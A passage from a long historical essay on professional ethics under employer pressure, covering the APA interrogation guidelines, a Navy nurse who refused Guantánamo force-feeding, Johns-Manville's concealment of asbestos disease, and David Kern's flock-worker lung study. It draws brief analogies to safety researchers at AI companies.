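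The evidence of coordination seems strong, since it consists largely of what the participants wrote to each other at the time. Motive is harder to prove, because a psychologist who sincerely believed that advisers prevented abuse would also have wanted a permissive rule and talked to Banks. But that belief would not explain the silence about Newman's marriage or the ghostwritten messages.

### The psychologists' reply and the lawsuit

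Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman published a long reply in October 2015. The Society for Military Psychology, which is the association's military division and sides with them, collects it with other responses in *The Hoffman Report*. The four called Hoffman's report "a rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief that ignores key facts". They complained mainly that it left out "very restrictive" Pentagon guidelines that already governed interrogations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo in 2005. If those guidelines did forbid abuse, then matching the association's rules to them did not allow it.

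This is a serious objection, and some of the history supports Banks. According to the Senate inquiry, he advised the Guantánamo team against using physical pressure in October 2002. Hoffman and his colleagues read the 2005 guidance differently and said that it did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. Even if Banks is right about the documents, the association would still have adopted a rule that added nothing to its members' orders, and the Pentagon could have changed those orders at any time.

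After readers sent comments, Hoffman announced some corrections in *Independent Review Report*, a letter to the association's special committee. In 2016 the association hired him again to consider the guidelines he was accused of omitting. Former chairs of its ethics committee objected that he would be reviewing his own work.

Banks and others sued Hoffman, Sidley Austin and the association for defamation in Washington in 2017, and the case is still open. The trial court dismissed it under a local law that protects public debate from meritless lawsuits. A panel of appeal judges disagreed in 2023 and held part of that law invalid. The full District of Columbia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) and sent the psychologists' other arguments back to the panel. The panel reversed the dismissal on 15 May 2026, and the defendants asked the full court to rehear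 the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' running account of the litigation, *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023).

The May ruling depended partly on a Pentagon guidance document for psychologists from March 2005. The judges thought a jury might read it as contradicting the report, and they wanted the two sides to exchange evidence first. In a brief for the defendants, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) replied that an honest misreading of an ambiguous document is not enough. If the psychologists count as public officials, which the judges left open, they must show that Hoffman knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. No court has yet decided whether Hoffman was wrong about the guidelines, and the psychologists could lose even if he was.

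### The 2015 ban

On 7 August 2015 the association's Council of Representatives voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Members had already bypassed the leadership in a 2008 ballot, voting to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violate international law unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent third party. The 2015 policy also put the 2008 vote into effect, so military psychologists could no longer treat detainees at Guantánamo.

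In response, the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees by the end of 2015. On 8 January 2016 Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, wrote to the association asking it to consider the department's objections. The withdrawal is good evidence that a professional rule can restrain an employer that never agreed to it, perhaps because many state licensing bodies use the association's code. But the rule also left detainees who wanted to see a psychologist with fewer to choose from. Supporters of the military psychologists cited this when they argued for a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees again, which the council voted down in August 2018.

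The ban was a policy, so the association could not discipline anyone under it without changing its ethics code. It asked members to comment on new wording for Standard 3.04, the rule on avoiding harm. The version that took effect in 2017 forbids psychologists from taking part in torture or cruel treatment but does not mention interrogations.

### How a code comes to serve the employer

Banks went into the 2005 meeting wanting what Hoffman and his colleagues call the association's "good housekeeping" seal of approval. In one respect, the new rules were worse for a psychologist who doubted an order than having no rules on interrogation. Before the meeting, the psychologist could at least appeal to the profession's general promise to do no harm, but afterwards a commander could reply that the profession had reviewed and approved this work.

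The military was meanwhile relying on the professions for guidance. The Defense Health Board, the Pentagon's outside medical advisers, considered how clinicians should balance their duties to patients and commanders in *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals* (2015). The board said, in part, that clinicians could rely on the standards of their professional societies. Four months later, Hoffman reported that Pentagon officials had helped write one of those standards.

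Something similar could happen if safety staff at AI companies write their own code of ethics, because nearly everyone with the right expertise works for an AI company, used to work for one or hopes to. It could happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the code forbids helping to release an "unsafe" model, and each company defines "unsafe" in its own policy. If a researcher objects to a launch, the company will answer that the model passed. A rule against signing a safety report that omits a known test result would be harder to bend, for the same reason that the psychiatrists' rule was.

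The comparison is limited because the psychologists' association was deciding about deliberate harm to prisoners and had good reason to think that abuse had already happened. AI researchers who write a vague rule may do so because they honestly disagree about what is dangerous. Keeping company staff out of the drafting would also exclude the people who know how the work is done. One of the members from the Pentagon told Hoffman's team that the 2005 report should have gone further. He took part in the meetings, but the people who chose the members, wrote the draft and knew about the marriage had already decided what kind of report they wanted.

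## Force-feeding at Guantánamo and the nurse who refused

The doctors and nurses who treated detainees at Guantánamo could not claim, as the advisers to interrogators did, that they had no patients. Their work included force-feeding prisoners who refused to eat. In the summer of 2014 a Navy nurse refused to continue, and for most of the next two years he did not know whether he would keep his career.

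### How the feeding worked

More than a hundred detainees went on hunger strike in the eighteen months to July 2014, according to Portside. They were protesting against prison conditions and indefinite detention, and the government had long since cleared many of them for release. The military stopped publishing daily figures on the strike in December 2013. A month later, Reprieve's *Report on Torturous Methods Used to Force Feed Guantanamo Bay Prisoners* (2014) counted 33 strikers, including 16 whom staff were force-feeding. Reprieve, a British legal group, represented one of the strikers, and outsiders could not check its figures without an official count.

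A senior medical officer chose which prisoners to force-feed, according to the Miami Herald's *Top nursing group backs Navy nurse who wouldn’t force-feed at Guantánamo*. Medical staff said they considered the prisoner's weight, signs of malnutrition and the number of meals he had missed. The prison's commander, an admiral with no medical training, then approved each case. Army guards shackled the prisoner into a chair with restraints at five points. A nurse passed a tube through his nose into his stomach, and a Navy corpsman, or enlisted medic, controlled the flow of liquid, typically a can of vanilla Ensure. This could happen twice a day. Prisoners who agreed to drink the supplement avoided the chair. Guards used force on some prisoners who would not leave their cells.

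### The Declaration of Malta and the case for feeding

The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991) calls forced feeding "never ethically acceptable". This ban was already in the version that applied in 2014, before the association last revised the declaration in 2017. The ban covers prisoners who are mentally competent, understand what fasting will do to them and have freely chosen it. A doctor may not feed such a person against his will even to save his life, and may not feed one prisoner to frighten others into eating. On dual loyalty, the declaration says that a doctor employed by a prison still owes the primary duty to the patient.

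Under the declaration, the doctor should still talk to the striker every day, in private, and explain how to limit the damage, for example by taking thiamine. He may feed a striker who has lost the capacity to decide and left no freely made refusal. A doctor whose conscience won't let him watch a patient starve should say so at the start and refer the patient to a colleague, but he may not override the patient's refusal.

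The argument for force-feeding is that a government controls everything about a prisoner's life, and so has a special responsibility to keep him alive. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes*, a 2017 article in an ethics journal, notes that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted life-saving force-feeding for roughly this reason, and contrasts that ruling with the Declaration of Malta's ban. Prisoners may also fast under pressure from other prisoners, a danger the declaration recognises. Guantánamo's commanders were also responsible for running the prison. From April 2013 they moved strikers into single cells, citing good order and discipline, and they called the feeding humane and medically sound.

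The argument that force-feeding preserves life is most persuasive when a man is close to death and nobody is sure what he wants, and much less so when the decision to feed him follows a formula of missed meals and body weight. Ronald Meister, the nurse's lawyer, said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Guantanamo Nurse Could Be Discharged For Not Force-Feeding Detainees* (2014) that staff did not talk to prisoners about their choices or establish whether they were competent. Meister was speaking for a client, and medical records that might settle the point are not public. But an admiral had to approve each decision to force-feed, which suggests that these decisions were not purely medical.

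No court had declared the practice unlawful. Abu Wa'el Dhiab, a Syrian prisoner, had sued to stop it. The judge criticised it harshly but refused in November 2014 to block the procedures while the case went on. Meister argued that an order to breach professional ethics is itself unlawful, just as the Navy cannot order a military lawyer to reveal a client's secrets. No court ruled on that argument, because the nurse never stood trial.

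### The refusal

The nurse, a lieutenant who has never made his name public, joined the Navy in 1996 and spent about ten years on submarines before it sent him to nursing school. He volunteered for Guantánamo and arrived in the spring of 2014. Dhiab is the only source for what the Navy told the nurse beforehand. He told his lawyer that the nurse had said, "before we came here, we were told a different story." In *For the First Time, A Nurse at Guantánamo Refuses to Take Part*, Worthington quotes the nurse as adding that what he saw was completely the opposite. Nobody has reported what the original story was.

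He took part in some feedings before he refused, around 4 July. According to Meister, the nurse had watched guards drag men from their cells and strap them down, and had seen that no one did what a nurse would normally do first, such as seek consent. Dhiab also reported that other nurses disliked the work but felt they couldn't object. "We are worried about our job, our rank," he said they told him. Dhiab was suing over the feeding and had a strong reason to stress such remarks, but a Navy spokesman confirmed that a member of the medical staff had refused.

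The military had sometimes dealt with such objections quietly. In a 2016 interview for Witness to Guantanamo, an oral history project, Meister said that under one commander the Navy asked doctors before posting them whether they would take part in force-feeding, and did not send those who refused. At another time, nurses already on the base could switch to other duties. His client was also given other duties at first. Meister believes that commanders left the nurse alone for a week or two, and sent him home and recommended prosecution only after the refusal became public through Dhiab. If so, they were reacting to the publicity rather than the refusal itself. The publicity also brought the nurse allies who later helped save his career.

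### Charges, discharge and security clearance

The admiral at Guantánamo proposed charging the nurse with dereliction of duty and added minor accusations, including swearing and letting a detainee keep honey in his cell. Back in New England, the nurse's commanding officer offered him a captain's mast, an informal hearing at which the commander acts as judge. The nurse declined, as sailors are entitled to do. This was risky because the commander then had to choose between a court martial, with heavier penalties, and no prosecution. In September 2014 the Navy decided not to prosecute.

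The Navy considered discharging the nurse instead. Lawfare's *Navy Weighing Fate of Nurse who Refused To Perform Guantanamo Force-Feeding Procedures* describes a procedure under which he might have had to justify his place in the Navy to a three-member Board of Inquiry, with at least one member from the Nurse Corps. He had served almost eighteen years, and a Navy pension normally requires twenty. Even an honourable discharge would have cost him the pension, and a worse one could also have cost him his veterans' benefits.

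The American Nurses Association wrote to the defence secretary in October 2014 that its code of ethics entitled the nurse to refuse. Physicians for Human Rights campaigned for him, and the American Medical Association wrote in support. Meister put their letters into the written defence, along with the Declaration of Malta and testimonials from people who had served with the nurse. On 22 April 2015 the Navy told him that no board was necessary. According to the Miami Herald's *Navy nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantánamo keeps his job*, the draft charges still stayed in his service record, where a promotion board could find them.

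His security clearance was still suspended, so he couldn't open patients' records and spent his days phoning sailors to arrange their check-ups. In July 2015 the Department of Defense told him it planned to revoke the clearance for good, which would have ended his career. Rosenberg (2015), in *Nursing group honors Navy nurse who wouldn’t force-feed at Guantánamo*, reported that the news came out in the same week that the nurses' association gave him an ethics award, which Meister collected.

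Physicians for Human Rights called the clearance move "backdoor retaliation". That may be right, but the office that handled clearances belonged to the department, not the Navy, and may only have been processing a case the Navy had already closed. By then the nurse's commanding officer, who had been wary at first, wanted him back at work. In January 2016 the Navy's surgeon general wrote that losing him would be "a loss to Navy medicine". The department restored the clearance on 8 April. The Miami Herald's *Navy reinstates nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantánamo* reported in May that he was treating patients again and was on course to retire in December after twenty years of service.

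### What the Defense Health Board recommended

In March 2015, halfway through the nurse's case, the Defense Health Board published its report on military medical ethics. The Pentagon's top health official had drafted the request for the report in 2011, so the nurse did not prompt it. But the nurse's case raised one of the request's two questions, which was how far medical staff may refuse procedures they object to.

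The board said commanders should excuse staff from any medical procedure that violates their professional code, the standards of their state licensing board, or their core religious or moral beliefs. The senior medical officer should then find someone equally qualified to take over. Objecting should not get anyone out of hardship duty, since people might otherwise claim objections to avoid unpleasant postings. Staff whose main job is to care for troops should also not be excused from a military operation because they think it is wrong. Under these rules, a nurse could refuse to insert a feeding tube but could not refuse to treat soldiers because he opposed the war.

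This distinction answers the most serious military objection to a right of refusal, which is that wounded soldiers cannot wait while a doctor decides whether he objects. The weak point is that the board also had the commander settle unresolved disputes about whether a procedure is ethical. The commander would hear both views and make the final decision on operational readiness. At Guantánamo, that commander could have been the admiral who approved the feedings.

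The Department of Defense responded with *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (2017). A May 2025 revision changed only some wording, to comply with an executive order. Much of what the board proposed on training and advice is now policy, but less of what it proposed on the power to refuse was adopted.

| Board's recommendation (2015) | Department's instruction (2017, revised 2025) |
|---|---|
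| The first ethical duty is to the patient | The patient is "a primary responsibility", but military necessity may call for "additional considerations" |
| Commanders should excuse staff from procedures that breach their code | Staff must know how to request recusal; nothing obliges a commander to grant it |
| Deployed staff can contact an ethics expert when their chain of command has not settled a concern | Staff can send questions to a dedicated mailbox |
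| Medical staff get independence and confidentiality similar to those of chaplains and military lawyers | No equivalent |
| The senior medical officer sits on the commander's staff and advises on ethics | The services must support medical staff in advising commanders directly |
| Staff get ethics training, and a debriefing after deployment | Adopted |

### The rules in 2026

The 2017 instruction protects expressions of conscience, including those based on a professional code of ethics, unless they could harm readiness, unit cohesion or discipline. It also allows punishment for anything that military law forbids. An admiral could probably still recommend charging a nurse who refused today with dereliction of duty. Some units have their own rules. The Air Force's 59th Medical Wing, for example, tells staff whose beliefs conflict with a treatment to notify a supervisor at once and ask to be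 excused.

Advice is easier to get than it was in 2014, though not always in confidence. The Defense Health Agency's *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (2021) requires the director of each military hospital to appoint an ethics chair, who must see every request for advice that goes to the central ethics office. The Navy's latest rules, the Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Medical Ethics* (11 June 2026), make its ethics committees purely advisory and do not mention refusal. They send requests from the fleet to the Navy's main committee through the operational chain of command. A nurse who objects to an order would have to send the question up through the people who gave it, unless he used the department's mailbox. The board had wanted an outside contact for disputes that the chain of command had failed to resolve.

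Congress went further than the board on reporting lines. The board had left medical staff under their commanders and asked only that the commanders listen, but a law now requires Guantánamo to have a chief medical officer. Under the Department of Defense instruction *Medical Program Support for Detainee Operations* (2019), as amended in 2021, this officer answers on most matters to the assistant secretary for health affairs in Washington, not to the prison's commander. If the commander rejects one of the officer's decisions about a detainee's care, the assistant secretary must settle the dispute within seven days. This is fairly close to the separate reporting line that Physicians for Human Rights proposed in 2002, but it does little for a nurse who disagrees with the chief medical officer. The instruction also still lists "significant weight loss" among the grounds for treating a detainee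 without consent.

### Why he kept his job, and what it changed

Medical ethics also supported the army doctor in Afghanistan, but she gave in and examined male detainees under threat of a court martial. The nurse had several advantages besides courage. He had a pro bono lawyer who had once been a Navy judge. Each attempt to remove him followed a procedure that gave him time and a chance to reply. His profession had a written code, and its national association was willing to explain it to the defense secretary. Meister also thought it may have helped that the nurse stayed anonymous, did not recruit others and plainly wanted to remain in the Navy. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but the surgeon general's letter looks important because it came from inside the Navy, from someone who outranked almost everyone else in the dispute.

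Force-feeding continued after the nurse refused. In May 2016 the military said that "a handful" of the 80 remaining detainees were on the list for tube feeding, while a lawyer for some of them put the number at seven or eight. There had been 16 in January 2014, but the Pentagon had since released some of the most determined strikers, including Dhiab. Vincent Iacopino, the medical director of Physicians for Human Rights, had welcomed the Navy's decision not to discharge the nurse but pointed out in *Navy Nurse Press Call* that department policy still compelled other staff to do the feeding. Meister knew of no one else who had refused, before or since, and thought that his client's two years of anguish would deter anyone considering it.

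A right of refusal lets a professional avoid taking part in harm, but it helps the patient only if replacements are scarce or the refusal makes someone with authority reconsider. Guantánamo had other nurses who could replace the one who refused. Similarly, an AI company might let a researcher decline to sign a safety report, but this would do little for the public if a colleague could sign instead and readers never learned of the objection. Resigning has the same weakness. A refusal would be more useful to the public if the company had to record it in the report.

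## Johns-Manville's doctors and the asbestos workers who were not told

The Guantánamo nurse and the prisoner could both see what force-feeding did to him, but asbestos does its harm so slowly that a worker can feel well for years after the damage begins. In the middle of the twentieth century, a company doctor was often the first to know that a worker had been harmed. At Johns-Manville, one of the largest asbestos companies in the United States, doctors routinely kept such findings from the workers.

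### Why the company knew first

Asbestos fibres that people breathe in can lodge in the lungs, where scar tissue forms around them. The resulting disease, asbestosis, starts with a slight cough and some breathlessness, and it can kill. *Protecting the workers*, a history of the British industry, describes it as incurable. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

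*Report of Barry I. Castleman*, an expert report for a lawsuit, describes a 1930 British survey that found asbestosis in 26 per cent of 363 workers. The rate was 80 per cent among those with at least twenty years in the industry, and nobody with less than five years had the disease. Cancer takes even longer to appear, and Kotelchuck (1975), in *Asbestos*, an article for an activist science magazine, put the delay at about twenty years for lung cancer and thirty for mesothelioma.

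An X-ray can show lung scarring before a man feels ill. Johns-Manville held the X-rays, the dust measurements and the employment records, so its doctors could see a pattern that no worker or family doctor could. Asbestosis becomes more likely and more severe the more dust a person inhales, so even without a cure, a man who learned about the scarring early could benefit by leaving the job.

Henry Plooy unloaded and swept up asbestos at Johns-Manville's plant in Stockton, California, between 1959 and 1963, and learned in 2007 that he had mesothelioma. He said he would have left the job if he had been told of the danger. He sued Metropolitan Life, an insurer that had advised Johns-Manville on dust for two decades. The Superior Court of California, Alameda County's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment and [Proposed] Statement of Decision*, which the judge drafted in March 2008, quotes Johns-Manville's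 internal documents at length and proposes awarding Plooy and his wife about $11 million. Johns-Manville had gone bankrupt decades earlier and took no part in the trial, so it never answered this evidence. But Metropolitan Life had good reason to dispute it, since it could be liable for helping Johns-Manville only if Johns-Manville had done wrong.

### Smith's report of 1949

In 1949 the company circulated a confidential study in which Kenneth Smith, one of its doctors, examined chest X-rays from 708 of its Canadian workers. Smith found "essentially normal and healthy lungs" in only four. Another group had slightly heavier shadows at the roots of the lungs, which he still considered normal. The rest had early asbestosis or scarring that ranged from very early to advanced.

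Smith advised against telling an older man about his lungs or moving him out of the dust, so that "the company can benefit by his many years of experience". The same memo gave a second reason, that the man could "live and work in peace", according to notes to the Asbestos Podcast, which a law firm produces.

In 1949, many doctors kept grave diagnoses from their patients, and protecting a patient's peace of mind was a fairly respectable reason to do so. Some people with an incurable disease would rather not know. But these men were still breathing the dust that had scarred their lungs, and a family doctor who hid the diagnosis could at least have told them to find another job.

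Smith inherited the policy. In 1933 the doctor at the company's plant in Waukegan, Illinois, suggested posters warning workers that asbestos dust was dangerous. He consulted Anthony Lanza, Metropolitan Life's expert on dust and a national authority. Lanza doubted that the hazard justified posters, especially "in view of the extraordinary legal situation", meaning a wave of lawsuits over dust disease. Metropolitan Life challenged the memo that records this advice, but the judge accepted it as genuine, partly because it matched Lanza's letters. Although Lanza was an outside expert, he too was thinking about what a warning might cost the employer.

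In 1955 Smith published the Canadian study in a medical journal. He now reported that 649 of the 708 men, or 91 per cent, had normal X-rays. The judge inferred that he had reached this number by counting men with heavier shadows and men with very early scarring as normal. Including the men with heavier shadows is defensible, since Smith had considered those shadows normal in 1949, but including the men with early scarring is much harder to defend. Smith evidently knew that the American Medical Association's code required company doctors to discuss examination results with each employee as if he were a private patient, because he described this rule to a meeting of the company's managers late that year.

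### An adviser without authority

Smith was Johns-Manville's medical director from 1952 to 1966, according to a ruling on the case-law site Leagle. The ruling was about the use of a 1976 deposition in which he said that he had asked for warning labels on the company's products and that the company had refused.

By 1976 Smith had an obvious interest in showing that his superiors had overruled him, but his account fits what the company said publicly. At a federal hearing in March 1972, Johns-Manville vice president Fred Pundsack opposed a proposal for warning labels, saying they would "destroy large amounts of the industry". The Cry Wolf Project reproduces his statement.

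Smith could not order a label. He could not order a new ventilation system either, because each plant manager was responsible for dust control and the plant had to pay for its own dust surveys. Even telling a man that he was ill seems to have needed approval from headquarters. In January 1963 the Waukegan plant had 71 "red slip" workers, whom doctors had identified as having a dust disease from their work, and 25 of them did not know. A company memo acknowledged that morality and medical ethics both favoured telling them, but warned that telling 25 people within a few weeks might cause "an undesirable panic or near panic". The company's solution for the "pink slips", which marked possible cases, was to destroy them.

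Smith had more control over the medical files. At a meeting in the late 1950s, he told other company doctors to set aside X-rays that showed early signs of disease and clip a handwritten note to each. They would destroy the note after discussing the case, leaving "nothing in our records as to a diagnosis". Smith considered this ethical because nobody had yet identified a man as having a disease without telling him. By preventing a diagnosis, he avoided breaking the rule that doctors must tell patients about one.

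Smith had a plan for reducing the dust. If it exceeded the permitted level where a man worked, Smith's group would warn the plant manager that they were going to tell the man he could not work there, and explain what that would cost in "dollars and cents and trouble". This was a reasonable tactic because Smith could not give the manager orders, but it worked only if the manager believed the threat. The judge concluded that the doctors either never carried out the plan or achieved very little with it.

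In February 1963 Smith told the Waukegan doctor that he had reviewed workers' X-rays partly to look for disease but "more importantly" to estimate how much compensation the company might owe. He had put nothing in the men's files and issued no red slips because, he said, he "was acting only as a consultant", in an advisory rather than a supervisory role.

That was true of the ventilation and the labels, but much less true of what patients were told. Kent Wise, who examined workers at the plant in Pittsburg, California, from 1962, testified that Smith had told him lung disease was not Wise's responsibility. The X-rays went to the plant from the office of Wise's father, his predecessor in the job. The company kept the dust counts secret from Wise, who assumed that the medical director was putting everything together and advising the men. He learned in 1969 that this was not happening. Smith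 had found signs of occupational lung disease in 11 of 23 long-serving men at that plant in 1957.

One former company doctor testified that he had informed the workers at his plant on his own initiative. Smith might have lost his job for doing the same, since he lacked the protection against dismissal that French and German law gives company doctors. There is no sign that he tried to publish against the company's wishes, as the American physician David Kern later did over a lung disease among textile workers. But the problem went beyond Smith. According to a government document in the CDC's archive, Waukegan did not routinely tell employees about abnormal lung-function tests until about 1979, well after he had left.

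### The Saranac Laboratory

Johns-Manville could keep its own X-rays private, but other people could also study asbestos, and the industry tried to influence what they published. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* reminded Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos, that Simpson had always asked the magazine to print nothing on asbestosis. A 1978 news report, which Common Dreams (2024) reposted, quotes Simpson telling Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, that "the less said about asbestos", the better.

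That year the federal government published a study in which Lanza's team had diagnosed asbestosis in 67 of 126 workers. Before publication, Brown and an outside lawyer saw the proofs and asked for changes. The lawyer pointed out that the company might want to oppose a bill giving workers compensation for asbestosis. Lanza removed a suggestion that asbestos might cause lung disease more readily than silica, and restored a sentence calling asbestosis milder than silicosis.

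In 1936 Johns-Manville and other asbestos companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York. The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, accepted that the companies would own the results and that he would submit reports for their approval before publication.

Gardner told Brown in February 1943 that eight of eleven mice that had inhaled long asbestos fibres for 15 to 24 months had developed malignant lung tumours, a result he had not been looking for. (He gave the rate as 81.8 per cent, which would be nine mice.) Mice that had inhaled other dusts had far fewer tumours. Gardner thought the result was suggestive but not conclusive, and he wanted to repeat the experiment with proper controls. The National Cancer Institute refused him a grant, and he died in 1946.

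Kenneth Lynch, who had co-written one of the first reports of lung cancer with asbestosis, then reviewed Gardner's manuscript. He said three times that it was fit to publish, including the findings on mouse tumours. Brown told a colleague that the finding "looks like dynamite". On 11 November 1948 the companies met in Johns-Manville's boardroom and agreed unanimously that the references to cancer and tumours should be removed. One company had already written that the report was "the property of those who advanced the funds", in a letter now held in ToxicDocs, an online archive of industry documents. Lanza, a trustee of the foundation that governed the laboratory, passed on the demand, and the laboratory complied. The paper appeared in January 1951 with a footnote describing it as "a complete survey of the entire experimental investigation".

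Brown had a scientific argument for cutting the cancer findings, because Gardner had not designed the experiments to study tumours. He even suggested cutting a reassuring finding about lung infections for the same reason. But Lanza told the laboratory to cut only the cancer findings. Later writers cited the 1951 paper as evidence that asbestos did not cause cancer.

Trade institute minutes in ToxicDocs record a Dr Smith, probably Kenneth, recommending "very strongly" that the industry investigate lung cancer and asbestosis. Quebec's mine owners paid for a study of about 6,000 miners, and a version of the report in ToxicDocs acknowledges Kenneth Smith's help. The 1957 draft said that workers who died with asbestosis had a significantly higher rate of lung cancer than expected. The published version of 1958 omitted this finding, after Smith and a colleague had reviewed the draft and commented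 on the deletion. Kotelchuck noted a more basic flaw in the study, which was that two-thirds of the miners were between 20 and 44, so most were too young to have developed a cancer that takes about twenty years to appear.

### How uncertain the science was

Metropolitan Life's expert witnesses argued that the link between asbestos and cancer was still in doubt at the time. One insisted that Gardner's mouse results were unpublishable, or would have made no difference. Another testified that most experts accepted the link with lung cancer by the early 1950s but that debate continued for several years.

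They were partly right. The first case reports, in 1935, only raised the possibility, and Gardner himself told the National Cancer Institute that his results meant nothing without a controlled experiment. Much stronger evidence came in 1955, when British records cited in Selikoff (1964) showed cancer of the lung or pleura in 65 of 365 people who had died with asbestosis. Scientists did not establish the link with mesothelioma until about 1960, when Plooy was already working at Stockton.

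But the companies had prolonged the uncertainty that their defenders later relied on. The judge pointed out that Saranac researchers had published a 1938 paper that found no cancer in animals, although that study also lacked controls and was not designed to study cancer. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the industry and many of its insurers had "systematically developed and then suppressed" evidence that asbestos caused cancer. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further and denies there was ever a legitimate scientific dispute. That seems too strong for 1943, given Gardner's own caution, but fair for the years after 1955.

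Doubts about cancer also do not excuse the silence about asbestosis. Johns-Manville knew by 1935 that its workers could get it, and at Waukegan in 1963 the company worried about panic, not about whether the diagnoses were right. The New Jersey Supreme Court avoided the historical question. According to ELR's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), a summary of the ruling, the court held that manufacturers could be strictly liable for failing to warn even if nobody could have discovered the danger at the time.

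### Who needs to be told

Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, and his colleagues eventually studied insulation workers through their union's welfare and retirement files, which the companies did not control. They found 45 deaths from lung cancer where they would have expected six or seven.

AI companies also hold test results that outsiders cannot see, and a safety researcher may have no more power than Smith had to delay a product or put a warning on it. Outsiders are in a better position than Selikoff was once the company releases a model, because they can test it themselves. Before release, an outside assessor who accepts terms like Gardner's may find a danger and be unable to publish it.

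The comparison is weaker on who needs the information. A Johns-Manville doctor could have helped a man by telling him privately about his own lungs, and the man could then have quit. An AI model can also put people outside the company at risk, and most of the people at risk can't avoid it by quitting a job. A safety researcher usually can't warn them one at a time, so the finding has to reach the public or a regulator, and competitors and shareholders are likely to hear it too. Asbestos also harmed people outside the company, including the insulation workers who used its products. Johns-Manville's doctors had never X-rayed most of them, but a warning label on the products might have reached them.

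## David Kern and the textile workers' lung disease

Unlike Kenneth Smith, David Kern did not draw his salary from the company whose workers he examined. He ran the occupational health service at Memorial Hospital in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, and taught at Brown University's medical school. In the mid-1990s he found a new lung disease at a local textile factory. The factory's owner, Microfibres, wanted him to keep the findings to himself and threatened to sue, but his own hospital told him not to present his results and then closed his programme.

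### The outbreak at Microfibres

Microfibres made a velvety upholstery fabric by cutting nylon filaments into very short fibres, called flock, and gluing them to a backing cloth. In 1994 a private doctor sent Kern one of the company's workers with a puzzling lung complaint. The company let Kern visit the factory and asked him to sign a secrecy agreement. More than a year later, he saw a second worker from the same factory.

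Both were young men with interstitial lung disease, in which inflammation and scarring stiffen the lungs so that less oxygen reaches the blood. The disease is rare, and the factory employed only about 170 people. The company asked Kern for help, and he asked the managers, the workers and their union to cooperate. He also urged the managers to call in the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal agency that investigates workplace hazards at the request of employers or employees' representatives. They did so in February 1996, while relations were still good. Urging them to call NIOSH may have been Kern's most useful step, because its investigators answered to neither Microfibres nor the hospital.

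In 1996 Kern's team searched for more cases. They gave workers with symptoms X-rays, CT scans and breathing tests, and if the results were abnormal and unexplained, they sampled fluid or tissue from the lungs. Kern, Crausman and colleagues reported eight cases in *Flock worker's lung* (1998). Among the 165 people they studied, interstitial lung disease was at least 48 times as common as normal. At the ordinary rate, a group that size would probably have had no cases over the same years.

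Similar clusters of disease had already appeared at the company's Canadian factory, and lung tissue from those patients showed many of the same changes, which made chance a less likely explanation. All eight Rhode Island patients improved after they left work. Telling a worker about this disease could therefore do more good than telling a man with asbestosis, whose lungs would not recover.

### What the agreement covered

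The agreement that Kern signed on his first visit barred him and his associates from disclosing trade secrets. According to CAUT's *Brown University Protects Company Fires Researcher*, it also covered secret steps in the manufacturing process, along with "the materials used and the products produced". (CAUT is the Canadian Association of University Teachers, which campaigned for Kern.)

Kern planned to describe the outbreak at a meeting of the American Thoracic Society, the professional body for lung specialists, and showed Microfibres a draft. The company threatened legal action. Kern offered to hold back publication and delete some material if the company would cooperate fully with the investigation, but it refused, and the consultancy ended. The offer shows he was willing to compromise on publication. It was also risky, because workers at other companies' flock factories would have stayed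 uninformed while he held back his findings.

The company's reading of the agreement had some basis in the text, because Kern suspected that nylon fibre caused the disease and nylon was one of "the materials used". Kern replied that the agreement had "little if any relevance to the current situation" and that, even if it did apply, it "should not be allowed to deter us from our professional responsibilities". The Los Angeles Times' *Secrecy Is Often the Price of Medical Research Funding* (1999) reported that he also insisted he had never signed anything as a consultant to the company. On that view, his 1994 signature covered a single visit about a single patient, not the investigation that Microfibres later asked for.

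### The hospital and the university

Memorial Hospital sided with the company and told Kern not to submit his findings to the conference, because he had offended the company and had signed the agreement. Kern pointed out that Microfibres gave money to the hospital and that several members of the owner's family sat on the hospital's corporation.

Kern appealed to his dean at Brown, who set up a committee of inquiry. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) describes the inquiry as the work of associate deans whom the dean had appointed. The committee still found a violation of Kern's academic freedom, but it concluded that the company had only wanted to avoid bad publicity and protect its economic position. The university said it had to take a "risk-averse stance" in such matters.

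Kern presented his findings in San Francisco on 21 May 1997. The same day, Brown University (1997) announced its full support for his right to publish. It also reported the committee's view that Microfibres was making a good-faith effort to fix the problem, having hired another doctor to continue Kern's work and stayed in contact with NIOSH. Monteiro (1997), an associate dean, went further in *An expression of support and praise for Dr. David Kern*, writing that Kern had a "moral and ethical responsibility" to publish.

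A week later, according to CAUT, the presidents of the hospital and the university each wrote to Kern that his five-year contract would end in June 1999 and would not be renewed. The hospital closed his programme, and he lost his place on the medical faculty as a result.

Brown's next president, Gordon Gee, gave the institutions' side in a letter that CAUT's *Academic Freedom Questioned in the David Kern Affair* reprints. Gee wrote that the occupational health service was not supporting itself, that the hospital had warned Kern about this earlier, and that it had tried at least once to offer him a different post. The hospital had also told the medical school in late 1996, months before the conference, that it would close the service. Brown had never been a party to the agreement, and nobody had consulted the university before Kern signed it.

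The closure can't have been a punishment for the presentation itself if the hospital had decided on it five months earlier. But Gee also wrote that relations between Kern and the hospital were already strained by then, so the decision could still have been a response to the dispute. Losing money also makes a service easier to close when its director has upset a donor. Gee dismissed the idea that Brown had feared offending a donor as an "old canard", but this doesn't answer Kern, who was talking about the hospital's donors.

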